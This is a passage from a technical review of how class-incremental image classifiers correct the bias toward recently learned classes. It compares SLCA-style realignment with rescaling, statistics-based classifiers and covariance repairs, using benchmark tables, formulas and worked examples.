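Two 2026 papers by Liu, Diao and colleagues also use an aligned head, and neither paper's ablation removes it. *Dynamical Adapter Fusion* merges the adapters of all tasks into a single set. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* keeps separate adapters but steers dissimilar classes toward different parts of the network. The last accuracies on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks and ImageNet-R in ten are as follows.

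| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| SLCA | 88.55 | 77.00 |
| MOS | 89.25 | 77.93 |
| Dynamical Adapter Fusion | 91.15 | 79.63 |
| Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification | 91.59 | 80.52 |

Progress since SLCA has thus come mostly from better ways of training the backbone. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also retrains the head on Gaussian samples, after correcting the stored means and covariances. *LCA* (2026), however, changes the alignment itself, replacing the alignment loss in both SLCA and MOS with its own.

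Tables like the one above probably don't show repeated independent tests of SLCA. *MOS* reports the same last and incremental accuracy for SLCA on ImageNet-R as the original paper, to two decimals, which would be very unlikely in a new run. The two papers from 2026 also report these figures.

Copying results can also make comparisons unequal. For ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places, Sun and colleagues list 20 tasks of ten classes, whereas both later papers describe ten tasks of 20 classes. Yet all three papers report the same accuracies, 61.30% for SLCA and 63.62% for MOS. If the descriptions are accurate, the newer methods were tested on an easier problem.

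The one figure that differs is MOS's score on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers misclassify them. It is 59.12% in the MOS paper and 56.22% in the two later ones. This 2.90-point difference is larger than the gain from alignment on CIFAR-100, so it is risky to estimate such gains by comparing numbers from different papers.

There is little evidence on longer sequences. Sun and colleagues report SLCA's accuracy over 20 tasks as about 3 points lower on CIFAR-100, and 2.5 points lower on CUB-200, than Zhang and colleagues found over ten. Neither group reports the slow learner's accuracy without alignment over 20 tasks. The gain from alignment would probably grow with the number of tasks, because the masked loss leaves another offset undetermined with each new task, and *STABLE* found very large accuracy losses from linear heads trained over 50 and 100 tasks.

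## Do simpler corrections work as well?

Some methods simpler than classifier alignment rescale the biased head. They recover much of the lost accuracy, but usually less than alignment does. Others discard the trained head and compute each class's score directly from stored statistics. The crudest of these does poorly, but the best has slightly outperformed a retrained head on the same backbone.

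### Rescaling the newest logits

BiC, short for bias correction, leaves the old classes' logits alone and adjusts those of the new classes with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class} \end{cases}$$

Wu and colleagues fit the two numbers after ordinary training, with the backbone and head frozen, by minimising cross-entropy on a small set with the same number of images from each class. These images must be held out from training because the network fits its few exemplars so closely that their features bunch together and no longer reflect the spread of unseen images from the old classes.

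BiC therefore needs stored images and must keep some out of training. With a tenth of the 2,000 exemplars held out, BiC raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.34% to 56.69%, closing about four fifths of the gap to the fully retrained head. Holding out a fifth gave 54.31%, and two fifths gave only 51.17%, because fewer exemplars were left to train the backbone. But BiC needs very few images per class to fit its two parameters. On a dataset of 10,000 people's faces, Wu and colleagues had five images of each previously learned person by the last step and held out one. BiC reached 87.98%, compared with 65.56% for iCaRL.

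Weight aligning needs no held-out images, because it computes its correction from the head itself. Zhao and colleagues multiply every new weight vector by the ratio of the average old norm to the average new norm:

$$\hat{w}_k = \gamma\, w_k, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{mean norm of the old weight vectors}}{\text{mean norm of the new weight vectors}}$$

If the new vectors are on average twice as long as the old ones, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the correction halves all new logits. In a five-step experiment on CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2% with distillation and from 43.3% to 50.8% without it. Distillation seemed useless before the correction but added 8.4 points after it.

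The network in that experiment still trained on exemplars, and weight aligning let it use all 2,000 for training. Zhao and colleagues say this is why weight aligning outperformed BiC on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 81.1% of images with weight aligning, compared with 73.2% with BiC. The BiC figure came from its original paper, so other differences in training may have contributed.

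The formula works only if long weight vectors cause the bias. Zhao and colleagues strengthen the link between vector length and bias by keeping all the head's weights positive during training. In the text classifiers of Zheng and colleagues, the new vectors were no longer than the old ones, so weight aligning would have had little to correct. With BERT-large, the new vectors were shorter, so $\gamma$ would exceed 1 and probably make the bias worse.

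Cosine normalisation removes the lengths during training. Hou, Pan and colleagues, in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, replace the inner product with the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between the weight vector and the features:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\eta \cos\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta \cos\theta_j}}$$

The network learns the scale $\eta$ along with its weights. Like the temperature in logit normalisation, $\eta$ lets probabilities get close to 1. The formula needs no old data, but Hou and colleagues kept 20 exemplars per class. They also added a distillation loss and a loss that separates old classes from new ones, so cosine normalisation accounts for only part of their method's gains.

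Zhao and colleagues tried something similar, fixing the length of every weight vector during training, and reached only 46.0%, compared with 59.2% for aligning the weights afterwards. They suspect that a constrained head forces the backbone to adapt more to the new classes, and that a bias in the backbone is harder to remove. Luo and colleagues, working on federated learning, gave much the same reason for correcting the head after training.

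### What rescaling cannot repair

The boundary between two classes consists of the feature vectors that give both the same logit. Rescaling the new logits doesn't affect the boundary between two old classes, such as cat and dog. It doesn't affect the boundary between two new classes either, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cancel:

$$\alpha\, w_k \cdot f + \beta = \alpha\, w_l \cdot f + \beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_k \cdot f = w_l \cdot f$$

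If a photograph of a cat has a higher logit for dog than for cat, no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will make the network label it correctly. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the network with distillation assigned 1,012 old-class images to another old class, so at least those images would remain mislabeled.

Rescaling can move the boundaries between old and new classes only in limited ways. Changing $\beta$ shifts a boundary without turning it. Changing $\alpha$ can turn it, since the boundary is perpendicular to $w_{\text{old}} - \alpha w_{\text{new}}$, but this vector always lies in the plane of the two existing weight vectors. Suppose that cats and cows differ most in a feature that responds to horns, and that both weight vectors have a zero for it. Retraining the head can give that feature a nonzero weight, but rescaling cannot.

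BiC also applies the same two numbers to all new classes, so it cannot lower the score for cow more than the score for horse. It adjusts only the newest task relative to all earlier ones, but with the masked loss, every task has its own undetermined offset. A head trained on ten tasks would therefore need separate corrections for nine of them.

### Stored images or stored statistics?

Zhang and colleagues compared BiC with SLCA, using the slow learner for both. BiC kept 1,000 images, while SLCA kept none. The table gives last accuracy as a percentage.

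| Benchmark | BiC, supervised pre-training | SLCA, supervised | BiC, self-supervised | SLCA, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.45 | 91.53 | 80.57 | 85.27 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.89 | 77.00 | 57.36 | 68.07 |
| CUB-200 | 81.91 | 84.71 | 74.39 | 73.01 |
| Cars-196 | 63.10 | 67.73 | 65.57 | 66.04 |

With supervised pre-training, SLCA leads on all four benchmarks. With self-supervised pre-training, BiC is 1.38 points ahead of SLCA on CUB-200 and almost equal to it on Cars-196. In incremental accuracy, the two methods tie at 82.13% on CUB-200, and BiC leads on Cars-196 with 73.95% to SLCA's 72.59%.

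BiC may do better on birds and cars because 1,000 images are a much larger share of those datasets. That number is about 17% of the training images in CUB-200 and 12% in Cars-196, but 4% in ImageNet-R and 2% in CIFAR-100.

The comparison is between whole methods, though, and the correction is only one part of each. On ImageNet-R with supervised pre-training, BiC scores 6.91 points below the slow learner with no correction. BiC's correction is just two numbers fitted to balanced data, which is unlikely to lower accuracy that much. Another part of the method is probably the cause, perhaps the repeated training on about five exemplars per class.

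With full covariances, SLCA also needs more memory on the 200-class benchmarks, 472 MB compared with about 151 MB for BiC's uncompressed images.

### Scores computed from the statistics

A learner that has stored a mean for each class can classify an image without a trained head, by choosing the class with the nearest mean. Expanding the squared distance and dropping the term that is the same for every class gives

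$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \arg\max_c \Bigl( \mu_c \cdot f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2 \Bigr)$$

The nearest-class-mean rule is a linear head whose weight vectors are the class means. The mean for cats depends only on photographs of cats, so as long as the backbone stays the same, a later session on cows cannot change it, and the order in which classes are learned makes no difference. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this rule the prevailing choice for pre-trained backbones. Its version scores each class by the cosine between the features and the class mean, so the lengths of the means don't matter.

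The rule is weak because it treats all features as equally informative. Suppose cats have a mean of $(0, 0)$ and cows of $(2, 2)$, and that in both classes the first feature has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 0.25. An image with features $(3, 0.2)$ has a squared distance of 9.04 from the cat mean and 4.24 from the cow mean, so the rule labels it a cow. But the first feature varies so much that a value of 3 is common for a cat, whereas a second feature of 0.2 would be very unusual for a cow. Dividing each squared difference by the variance gives 1.16 for cat and 13.07 for cow, so the image is labeled a cat instead.

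Linear discriminant analysis makes this adjustment with one covariance $\Sigma$ for all classes, which also takes correlations into account. For equally common classes, the score is

$$g_c(x) = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

This is again a linear head, now with the weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. In *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025), the backbone and the shared covariance are both fixed, and each new image changes only the running mean of its own class, so nothing learned about other classes can be lost. If the learner updates the covariance instead, the weight vectors of old classes change, but the same matrix applies to every class, so the update doesn't favor the newest ones.

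A third rule gives each class its own covariance. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) writes the full Gaussian score, which is lowest for the most probable class, as

$$s_c(x) = (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c - 2\log\pi_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the data. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the mean relative to the class's own spread. Many methods keep only this term, including *Two-Way Is Better Than One* itself. *FeCAM* (2023) gave its name to this type of classifier.

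Dropping the second term can greatly reduce accuracy if some classes are much more spread out than others. In the earlier example of two classes with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the squared Mahalanobis distances are $x^2$ and $x^2/9$. The wider class therefore has the smaller distance for every input except 0, and accuracy falls from 74% with the full rule to 50%. Mahalanobis distances also become unreliable when a covariance is estimated from only a few images.

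Ridge regression takes a different approach and fits the scores to the labels by least squares. RanPAC applies it to random features: a fixed random matrix $R$ turns the 768 features into 10,000, and negative values become zero. For the resulting vector $h = \max(0, R f(x))$ and a label vector $y$ with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, the learner keeps two running sums and solves for the weights:

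$$G = \sum h h^\top, \qquad Q = \sum h y^\top, \qquad W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} Q$$

Here, $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. An image's scores are $W^\top h$. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the weights after the last task are exactly those from fitting all the tasks at once. This holds for any feature distribution, Gaussian or not, but it requires a frozen backbone. RanPAC trains its backbone on the first task only.

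The rules differ greatly in how much memory they need. The table shows the memory for 100 classes, with 32-bit numbers and ViT-B/16 features.

| Rule | Stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | Means | 0.3 MB |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Means and one covariance | 2.7 MB |
| Gaussian rule | Means and a covariance per class | 236 MB |
| Ridge regression on 10,000 random features | $G$ and $Q$ | 404 MB |

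Ridge regression uses nearly all of its memory to store $G$, whose size doesn't depend on the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, ridge regression needs about 440 MB, while the Gaussian rule needs 2.4 GB.

### Comparing the rules with one another

The nearest-class-mean rule easily outperforms a badly biased head, as the large gains in *STABLE* show, but it tends to score lower than a balanced one. Hou and colleagues trained networks on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50. The network trained with iCaRL scored 51.80% with its trained head and 59.13% with class means computed from exemplars. With their own method, which reduces the bias during training, the trained head scored higher, at 62.34% compared with 60.21% for the class means.

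Nearest class mean also does worse than rules that use more information. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) compared it with ridge regression and a least-squares version of the support vector machine, another linear classifier, on identical features. Nearest class mean was consistently the worst of the three.

*Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) tested seven classification rules on one fixed feature extractor, without pre-training. Linear discriminant analysis was the most accurate. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, using the higher of two accuracy measures, nearest class mean scored 23.56%, the Mahalanobis rule 49.36% and ridge regression 50.97%. Discriminant analysis scored 24.72% when it used only variances, so almost all of its advantage over nearest class mean came from correlations between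 features. SLCA loses less than a point without those correlations, but it uses pre-trained features, which may be less correlated.

The ranking below first place varied by dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis rule fell to 21.58%, below nearest class mean at 25.29%. The paper attributes this to the rule's separate covariance for each class, which takes more data to estimate than a shared one.

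### Does retraining add anything?

In theory, if the stored Gaussians are exactly right, sampling from them and retraining the head gains little over computing a classifier directly from them. When all classes have the same covariance, linear discriminant analysis already gives the true class probabilities. These probabilities minimise expected cross-entropy, which is the loss that retraining minimises on samples, so retraining can only approximate the same answer. When the covariances differ, the full Gaussian rule is optimal, and a linear head cannot reproduce its curved boundaries.

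Retraining is more accurate than discriminant analysis when the covariances differ but the head has to be linear. Suppose again that the old class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new class has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Discriminant analysis averages the two variances and puts the boundary halfway between the means, at 2, which gives an average error of 9.1%. A head trained on samples from the separate Gaussians puts the boundary near 1.5, closer to the narrower class, and lowers the error to about 8.6%. The full Gaussian rule has an error of 8.5%.

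Comparisons between published methods don't settle how much this matters in practice. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Continual Learning with Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (Rao, Xu and colleagues) reports results for RanPAC and SLCA on the same pre-trained networks. With self-supervised pre-training, RanPAC is 1.0 to 1.4 points ahead on three benchmarks and 2.8 points behind on Cars-196. With supervised pre-training, RanPAC scores 53.84% on Cars-196 and SLCA scores 67.73%. But a second paper from the same group, *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Rao, Ha and colleagues, 2026), gives RanPAC 72.24% in that setting, a figure taken from other researchers that would put it ahead of SLCA. The two methods also differ in their features as well as their heads, because RanPAC stops training its backbone after the first task.

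The second paper also contains a much cleaner test, in which all three heads use the same backbone and the same stored statistics. It combines seven image collections into 1,001 classes, with at most 128 training images each, and splits them into 14 tasks. One head is linear and retrained on 256 samples per class. Another uses linear discriminant analysis. The third uses the Gaussian rule with a regularised covariance, a mixture of the class's own covariance, the average over all classes and the identity matrix:

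$$\Sigma_c^{\text{reg}} = 0.2\,\Sigma_c + 2.0\,\Sigma_{\text{avg}} + 0.5\, I$$

Rao and colleagues tested the heads in 45 settings, which combined three kinds of pre-training with 15 ways of training the backbone and updating the statistics. The Gaussian rule beat the retrained head in 44 settings, and the retrained head beat discriminant analysis in 40. The table shows the average leads in percentage points.

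| Pre-training | Gaussian rule over retrained head | Retrained head over discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, self-supervised | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, supervised | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| CLIP, on images with captions | 1.5 | 0.6 |

This is the order that theory predicts for classes with different covariances. The size of the first lead is less certain. The Gaussian rule is the paper's own proposal, and the paper's description of the retrained head doesn't mention logit normalisation, which added between 0.8 and 2.6 points to SLCA on three of four benchmarks. Adding it might reduce the lead. The 45 settings also share the same images and only three pre-trained networks, so they are far from independent.

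The Gaussian rule succeeds because of the regularisation. When Rao and colleagues used each class's own covariance alone, the rule did worse than the retrained head. They also found that the rule works best when the shared covariance dominates the mixture, whereas the retrained head works best when the samples come almost entirely from each class's own covariance. They don't explain why. One possibility is that the rule has to invert the covariance, so a variance estimated as far too small makes a harmless deviation look enormous. Sampling doesn't invert the covariance, so the same error only produces samples that vary too little in that direction. If so, retraining is the safer choice when covariance estimates are poor and there is no validation data for tuning the mixture.

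Retraining took at most 5% of SLCA's running time, though Rao and colleagues criticise it as slow. The Gaussian rule needs more computation at test time. With 1,001 classes, it takes about 590 million multiplications per image, compared with 0.8 million for a linear head, but the backbone takes roughly 17 billion. Rao and colleagues reduce the 590 million to about 50 million by keeping only the 64 main directions of each class's covariance, and the 44 wins are for this reduced version.

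## When is one Gaussian per class a good enough stand-in for the missing data?

Realignment assumes that one mean and one covariance adequately describe a class's features. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that pre-training produces well-distributed features, so each class "tends to be single-peaked" and a Gaussian suits it. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* adopts their assumption. However, a class with a single peak can still have the wrong shape, for instance with many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Even if the features are Gaussian, the learner has to estimate the covariance from the images it has, which may be too few.

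### Are the features Gaussian?

A Gaussian seems to be about the right shape for features from the kind of backbone that SLCA uses. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, subtracted the class mean from every training feature vector and compared the results with a Gaussian along three directions. Features from a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K were close to Gaussian. Two other vision transformers, SwinV2 and DeiT3, had much heavier tails, meaning that more of their features lay far from the class mean. The test pooled all classes, so it could have missed individual classes whose features are not Gaussian.

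The lengths of the feature vectors show the same difference. A Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions produces vectors of nearly equal length, because many independent deviations average out. The ViT-B/16's vectors roughly followed this pattern, while SwinV2's varied far more, both within and between classes. Dividing each vector by its length brought the features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 closer to a Gaussian. Müller and Hein used this normalization to detect images from unknown classes, so it's unclear whether it would also improve realignment.

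The mean squared relative difference between each class's variance and the average over all classes was 0.05 for the ViT-B/16, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.26 for SwinV2, or typical differences of about 22%, 49% and 51%. A single shared covariance should therefore lose much less with the ViT-B/16 than with the other two.

Features from convolutional networks fit the Gaussian assumption less well. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) found that features in ResNet and VGG networks had long upper tails, which grew longer in deeper layers on harder datasets. Its histograms apparently pool all classes, though, and a feature that responds only to cats would have a long tail over a whole dataset even if its values for cats alone were Gaussian. *Igeood* (2022) tested whether each feature was Gaussian within each class in a DenseNet, another convolutional network. Most layers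 passed, but the penultimate layer, whose output goes to the head, sometimes failed.

*Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) shows histograms of individual features that roughly match Gaussian curves for two randomly chosen categories. But plotting one feature at a time can easily hide a second peak. Suppose half of a class's images lie 10 standard deviations from the other half, in a direction that involves all 768 features equally. On each feature, the halves differ by only $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$ standard deviations, so the histogram looks like a single bell curve.

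### Classes with two appearances

A class of cats might contain both photographs and drawings, which have very different features. Suppose that photographs make up 90% of the class and have a mean of $-10$ on some feature, while drawings have a mean of 0. A new class, cows, has a mean of 4, and all three groups have a variance of 1. The stored Gaussian for cats then has a mean of $-9$ and a variance of 10. About 8.4% of real cats have a value above $-1$, but only 0.6% of samples from the Gaussian do.

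The head is therefore trained on too few cat samples near the cows. The boundary with the fewest errors on the real classes is at 1.42 and misclassifies 8% of the drawings. The best boundary for samples from the stored Gaussians is at 0.60, where the head would misclassify 27% of the drawings. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, so the added errors are mainly on drawings, the rarer appearance.

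Storing a separate Gaussian for drawings would correct this boundary, unless another class lies directly between photographs and drawings. A linear head gives each class a convex region, so if it labels two feature vectors as cats, it also labels every point on the line between them as a cat.

Several methods store more than one centre per class. *Steering Prototypes with Prompt-tuning for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2023) argues that using a single mean assumes the class is convex and spreads equally in all directions. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) stores several centres with their variances, and *Continual Learning with Fully Probabilistic Models* (2021) generates its replay data from a mixture of Gaussians.

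There is little evidence that pre-trained transformers need more than one Gaussian per class. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023) adapts a frozen transformer with small learned inputs (prompts) and retrains the head on sampled features. Storing about five centres per class worked about as well as storing one Gaussian. *CBCL-PR* (2023) divides each class into clusters and trains its classifier on features sampled from them. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than a nearest-class-mean rule. But that rule uses only one centre per class and ignores spread, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra centres contributed.

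Mixtures are also harder to fit. Korycki and Krawczyk (2023), in *Class-Incremental Mixture of Gaussians for Deep Continual Learning*, warn that gradient training often leaves one component modelling all the data. To prevent this, they first divide each class into clusters and make each component fit its own cluster. Each covariance must then be estimated from less data. If thirty photographs of a sparrow were split into five equal clusters, each cluster would have only six.

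### Thirty images in 768 dimensions

Even thirty images are far too few to estimate a full covariance. A 768 × 768 covariance has 295,296 distinct entries, while thirty feature vectors contain only 23,040 numbers. One can see the consequence by writing a sample directly in terms of the $N$ training features $f_i$:

$$r = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,(f_i - \mu)$$

Here, the $z_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. These samples have exactly the stored covariance. Each is the mean plus a combination of the thirty deviations $f_i - \mu$. The deviations add up to zero, so at most 29 of them are linearly independent. Every sample therefore lies in an affine subspace of at most 29 dimensions, and the class appears to have no variance in the other 739 directions.

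The rank of the covariance is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. None of the four main benchmarks has enough images per class for the covariance to have full rank.

| Benchmark | Training images per class | Highest possible rank, out of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 499 |
| ImageNet-R | about 120 | 119 |
| Cars-196 | about 42 | 41 |
| CUB-200 | about 30 | 29 |

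The missing variance can cause the head to learn a false distinction between classes. Suppose two kinds of sparrow have the same true mean in some direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The means of thirty photographs of each will typically differ by about 0.26 by chance. If the replayed samples have no variance in that direction, this difference separates them perfectly, so the head can learn to rely on it even though it would not help classify new photographs.

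Retraining the head on the thirty real feature vectors would carry the same risk, because they lie in the same slice. The slice therefore can't be the reason SLCA's samples train a worse head on Cars-196 than real features do. Realignment can also be useful despite the slice, since the gain on CUB-200 was among the largest.

### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry of the covariance, which gives every direction some variance. If a class has variances of 9 and 0 in two directions, adding 1 makes them 10 and 1. However, the added variance doesn't reflect the class's real shape. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the directions that had no variance still have almost none, and if it is too large, neighbouring classes overlap.

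Shrinkage mixes the covariance with a more reliable matrix $T$:

$$\Sigma_c' = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_c + \alpha\, T$$

If $T$ is the identity matrix times the average variance and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the variances of 9 and 0 become 6.75 and 2.25. Their total stays the same, but the Gaussian is now rounder than the real class.

Alternatively, $T$ can be the average covariance of all classes, which covers every direction in which any class's samples vary. After the first 20 classes of CUB-200, the average has a rank of at most 20 × 29 = 580, but after 40 classes it can reach the full 768. Using the average gives each class's Gaussian a realistic shape based on other classes, but blurs what is distinctive about that class.

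The third repair keeps only the variances. The matrix then has full rank as long as every feature varies, and thirty images are enough to estimate each variance to within about 26%. But dropping the correlations can greatly increase the error. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and two classes differ only in the mean of the first feature, by 1. A classifier that uses the correlation can subtract most of the variation the features share, and its error is 12.6%. A classifier that uses only the variances ignores the second feature and has an error of 30.9%.

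In practice, the accuracy lost by keeping only variances depends on the network. SLCA lost less than a point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network from scratch and classified with the Gaussian rule instead of a retrained head. Using variances alone lowered last accuracy from 46.1% to 41.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.1% to 45.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

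Another way to deal with small classes is to reduce the number of features. Rypeść and colleagues added a layer that compresses the features to 64 dimensions, or 32 for fine-grained datasets. They acknowledge that this can limit what the network represents.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* describes FeTrIL, a method that needs no covariance at all. It takes real features of a new class and moves them to an old class's mean:

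$$\hat f = f_{\text{new}} + \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}$$

The resulting features can have any shape, Gaussian or not, but the method assumes that old and new classes have the same one.

### How the statistics can restore the bias

Low-rank covariances cause a different problem when old classes have lower ranks than new ones. Rypeść and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on the ImageNet subset, split into ten tasks. After each task, they measured how many directions were needed to explain 95% of the variance of all features. This number rose with each task for every type of distillation they tried. As a result, the covariances stored for early classes had lower ranks than those stored for later ones. All the ranks were well below the network's 512 dimensions, a problem known as dimensionality collapse.

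Early classes have almost no stored variance in many directions, so even small deviations in those directions produce very large Mahalanobis distances, which biases classification toward recent tasks. Rypeść and colleagues found that the average distance was much larger for early tasks, and they attribute this to numerical instability when inverting the covariance matrices.

Sampling had a similar effect. A linear head trained on features drawn from the stored Gaussians produced higher average logits for recent tasks. Realignment removes the bias that sequential training gives the head, but the stored statistics can therefore introduce a new one, even when every class has the same number of samples.

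They explain less about why this happens without any matrix inversion. One plausible reason is that the samples of early classes have too little spread. Suppose an old class has a mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, but its images now have a standard deviation of 1 because the backbone has since learned to represent more variation. A new class has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary for the samples is at 1.42, while the best boundary for the real images is at 2. With the boundary at 1.42, the head labels 7.8% of the old class as new but only 0.5% of the new class as old.

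This may be less of a problem for pre-trained transformers, because their features already vary in many directions before the first task. The rank measurements come from a network trained from scratch, so they don't show whether pre-training helps.

The remedy of Rypeść and colleagues, called AdaGauss, adds an anti-collapse loss to the training of the backbone. (It also adapts the stored statistics after each task.) For each batch of images, it computes the covariance of the $S$ features and its Cholesky factor, the same triangular matrix that SLCA can use to draw samples. If $a_i$ is the factor's $i$-th diagonal entry, the loss is

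$$L_{AC} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \min(a_i, 1)$$

Each $a_i$ is the standard deviation that remains in feature $i$ after one predicts it as well as possible from the features before it, using a linear formula. If the feature is just a combination of earlier ones, $a_i$ is zero. For example, take a first feature with a variance of 4 and a second that is always half the first:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

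The diagonal entries are 2 and 0, so the loss is $-0.5$. Training can lower it to $-1$ by giving the second feature enough variation of its own. The minimum in the formula caps each entry's contribution at 1, so the loss doesn't push the features to spread without limit.

This loss reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance across directions from about 120,000 to about 84. Combined with distillation that compares old and new features through a small trained network, it gave the class covariances a full rank of 64 in every task.

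Rypeść and colleagues also replaced the anti-collapse loss with shrinkage, with its strength chosen on validation data. Last accuracy fell by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on the ImageNet subset, which suggests that training features to vary in every direction works better than repairing the covariances afterwards. These accuracies are for the Gaussian rule, which inverts the covariances, so the benefit may be smaller for a retrained head.

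The loss is also harder to use with more features. The covariance of a batch of 128 images has rank at most 127, which is enough for 64 features but not for the 768 of a ViT-B/16. The loss can't make up for too little data either, because the covariance of 30 images has rank at most 29.

### Samples that fall among other classes

Some samples land far from their own class mean and closer to another. If the stored Gaussians are accurate, these samples help train the head where real classes overlap. If a Gaussian is too wide or has the wrong shape, such samples train the head to mislabel another class's region. For this reason, *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) criticises the common practice of adding the same noise in every direction.

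One response is to avoid such samples. Bai and colleagues kept only the most probable of 1,000 draws and reached a final accuracy of 60.41% on CIFAR-100 after 20 incremental steps, compared with 54.08% when they added random Gaussian noise to the class means. But their method also uses each class's own covariance, so filtering the draws may account for little of the improvement.

*LCA*, short for local classifier alignment, keeps the samples and changes the loss. For class $i$, the loss is

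$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(z)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\ell(z) - \ell(z')|\,\bigr]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are samples from the class's Gaussian, $\ell$ is the loss on a single sample, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The total is the mean of $L_i$ over all classes. The first term is the usual alignment loss, and the second penalises uneven losses within a class. Suppose four samples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3. Their mean is 0.4, and the average difference over all pairs, including each sample paired with itself, is 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 0.445. Four samples with a loss of 0.4 each would have a total of only 0.4.

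*LCA* presents the penalty as a way to reduce the influence of stray samples. The gradient does the opposite. If one sorts $n$ samples from lowest to highest loss, the penalty multiplies the weight of the $k$-th sample by

$$1 + \frac{2\lambda(2k - n - 1)}{n}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and many samples, a sample's weight ranges from about 0.8 for the easiest to 1.2 for the hardest. Stray samples usually have high losses, so they gain weight. The benefit may instead come from the lower weight on easy samples, which reduces the pressure on the head to become ever more confident about them. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the easiest samples get a negative weight, and training pushes the head toward higher loss on them. This fits the paper's finding that too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

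The paper also derives a bound on the expected loss. With $m$ samples for each of $C$ classes, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$L_{\text{expected}} \le L_{\text{samples}} + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \bar\epsilon_i + \ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 4}{m} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mC}}$$

Here, $L_{\text{samples}}$ is the loss on the samples used for training, $\bar\epsilon_i$ measures how much the loss varies near the mean of class $i$, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. The bound is low if the head has a low loss on its training samples, the loss varies little within each class, and there are many samples. With 512 samples for each of 100 classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about $0.053\,\ell_{\max}$.

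The bound is of limited use for real images. Its left side is the expected loss on new samples from the stored Gaussians, so a low value doesn't mean that those Gaussians resemble the real features. The bound also assumes that the loss has a maximum, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't, and that the statistics stay fixed. The proof treats each class's samples as if they all fell in the area around their own mean, so it leaves out the stray samples that motivated the method.

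The experimental evidence is stronger. The paper tests the method on a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, merging the adapters from successive tasks into one set. The table gives incremental accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The paper reports results for plain alignment, without the penalty, on only three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No alignment | Plain alignment | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
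| CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | – | 94.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 84.3 | – | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 66.5 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| CUB-200 | 86.7 | – | 90.8 |
| OmniBenchmark | 81.1 | – | 81.4 |
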